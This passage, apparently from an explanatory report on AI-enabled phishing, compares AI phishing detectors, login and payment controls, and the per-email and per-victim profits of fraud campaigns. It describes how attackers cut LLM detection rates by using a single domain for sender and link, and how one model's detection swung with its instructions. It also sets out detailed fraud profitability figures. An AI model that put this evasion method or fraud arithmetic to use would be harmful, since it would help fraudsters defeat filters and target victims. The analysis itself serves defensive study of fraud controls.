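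Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key, so phishing for passwords succeeds less often. Czybik and colleagues recommend it for every critical service, along with limits on what each account can reach, because some people will click phishing links no matter what training they get. Logins that work only on the genuine website are stronger than one-time passcodes, because a fraudster can trick a customer into revealing a passcode.

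Better logins don't help when the victim logs in and sends the money willingly. But fraud on payments that customers never approved cost £703 million in Britain in 2025, more than fraud on payments they did approve, and better logins could still prevent a lot of it.

Training staff to spot phishing has a weaker record. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive lessons measurably reduced clicks. Specific warnings may work better, as they did for the role-playing secretaries in the 2024 phone experiment.

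### Can AI spot the messages?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the phishing emails in its 2024 test, while the German university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949. These results seem to contradict each other.

The choice of emails explains part of the difference. Heiding and colleagues had generated 301 of the 363 phishing emails in Claude's test with their own AI tool, and human experts had written nine more. Claude caught all 310 of these but only 43 (81%) of the other 53, which came from databases of ordinary phishing emails. Because most of the test emails came from one tool, the result mainly shows that Claude recognised that tool's emails, not that it can recognise phishing in general.

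The two detectors also had different tasks. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude directly whether each email was suspicious. A commercial filter decides what to do with all an organisation's mail and has to avoid blocking honest messages. Such filters depend heavily on known bad links, sender reputations and repeated wording, but the university emails had new senders and individual text. The figure also depends on how fully the detection test removed the filter's exemption for the researchers' server. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same emails.

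Litvak's newer test is larger, and AI did worse in it. He gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links, under ten sets of instructions. The best results caught 93.7% of the phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the legitimate emails. If one email in a thousand were phishing, as in the earlier screening example, about 98% of the blocked emails would be legitimate. One model, GPT-4o mini, let through under 1% of phishing when told to prioritise security and 97% when told to prioritise efficiency. Only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions looked worth using once Litvak penalised false alarms.

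Under the best instructions, models compared the sender's domain with the link's domain, because careless phishers often use different ones. Attackers who registered a single domain for both, which costs about a dollar, cut the detection rate by up to half. The emails at the German university also used one domain for both, so such instructions would probably have missed many of them. Litvak suggests giving models outside information, such as the domain's age, which the fraudster can't change by rewriting the email.

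Banks can use AI on payments as well as messages. A payment is harder to disguise than an email because the money has to reach an account the fraudster controls. The AI decoys in the earlier simulation exploit the same weakness by collecting the details of mule accounts.

### Comparing the levers

The formula for expected profit shows what each kind of control is worth. The table starts from the earlier example at the middle conversion rate of 2.35%, in which a personal AI email earns about 32 cents and costs three cents to produce. The table leaves out the extra cent for sending.

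The last column gives the profit per victim, which is what matters to a fraudster short of mule accounts. Finding one victim takes about 425 emails, which cost about $13.

| Change | Controls that push this way | Profit per email, free address | Profit per email, 20-cent name | Profit per victim, free addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $0.29 | $0.09 | $123 |
| Payout halved | Spending limits, freezing money in mule accounts | $0.13 | −$0.07 | $55 |
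| Conversion halved | Payment holds, payee checks, better logins | $0.13 | −$0.07 | $110 |
| Half the records useless | Broker rules | $0.13 | −$0.07 | $110 |
| Message cost doubled | Model safeguards | $0.26 | $0.06 | $110 |

In every column, halving the payout does at least as much damage as any other change. In the last column it does far more, because a fraudster can make up for a lower conversion rate or a worse list by sending more three-cent emails, but can't make up for money that never leaves the mule's account. Doubling the cost of the message has little effect.

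This ranking still holds at a much lower conversion rate. At 0.6%, the profit on a free address is five cents, which falls to one cent if the payout halves and two cents if the message cost doubles. The ranking reverses only when an email earns less than twice what it costs. Real campaigns may be nearer that point than the formula suggests, since it seems to overstate profits. Almost any control could make a fraud that close to break-even unprofitable.

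Frauds with large payouts are the hardest to make unprofitable. The fraud described earlier earns a dollar per person contacted, and halving its payout still leaves a profit of 47 cents per person with a free address or 27 cents with a bought name.

Whether a fraudster has to buy names affects profit more than which of the three halvings applies. Any one of the halvings still leaves a good profit if addresses are free, but causes a loss if names cost 20 cents each. Payment controls would therefore work best against frauds that depend on brokers, such as those aimed at older people with no public page.

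Halving is also more than any of these controls has yet achieved. If Britain's 21% fall came entirely from lower income per attempt, the same fall would cut the email's income from 32 cents to 25. Profit would drop from 29 cents to 22 for a free address, and from nine cents to two for a bought name. If attempts rose, as BioCatch's figures suggest, income per attempt fell by more than 21%. Safeguards on commercial models would not reduce these profits, because the 10% click rate came from open-weight models.
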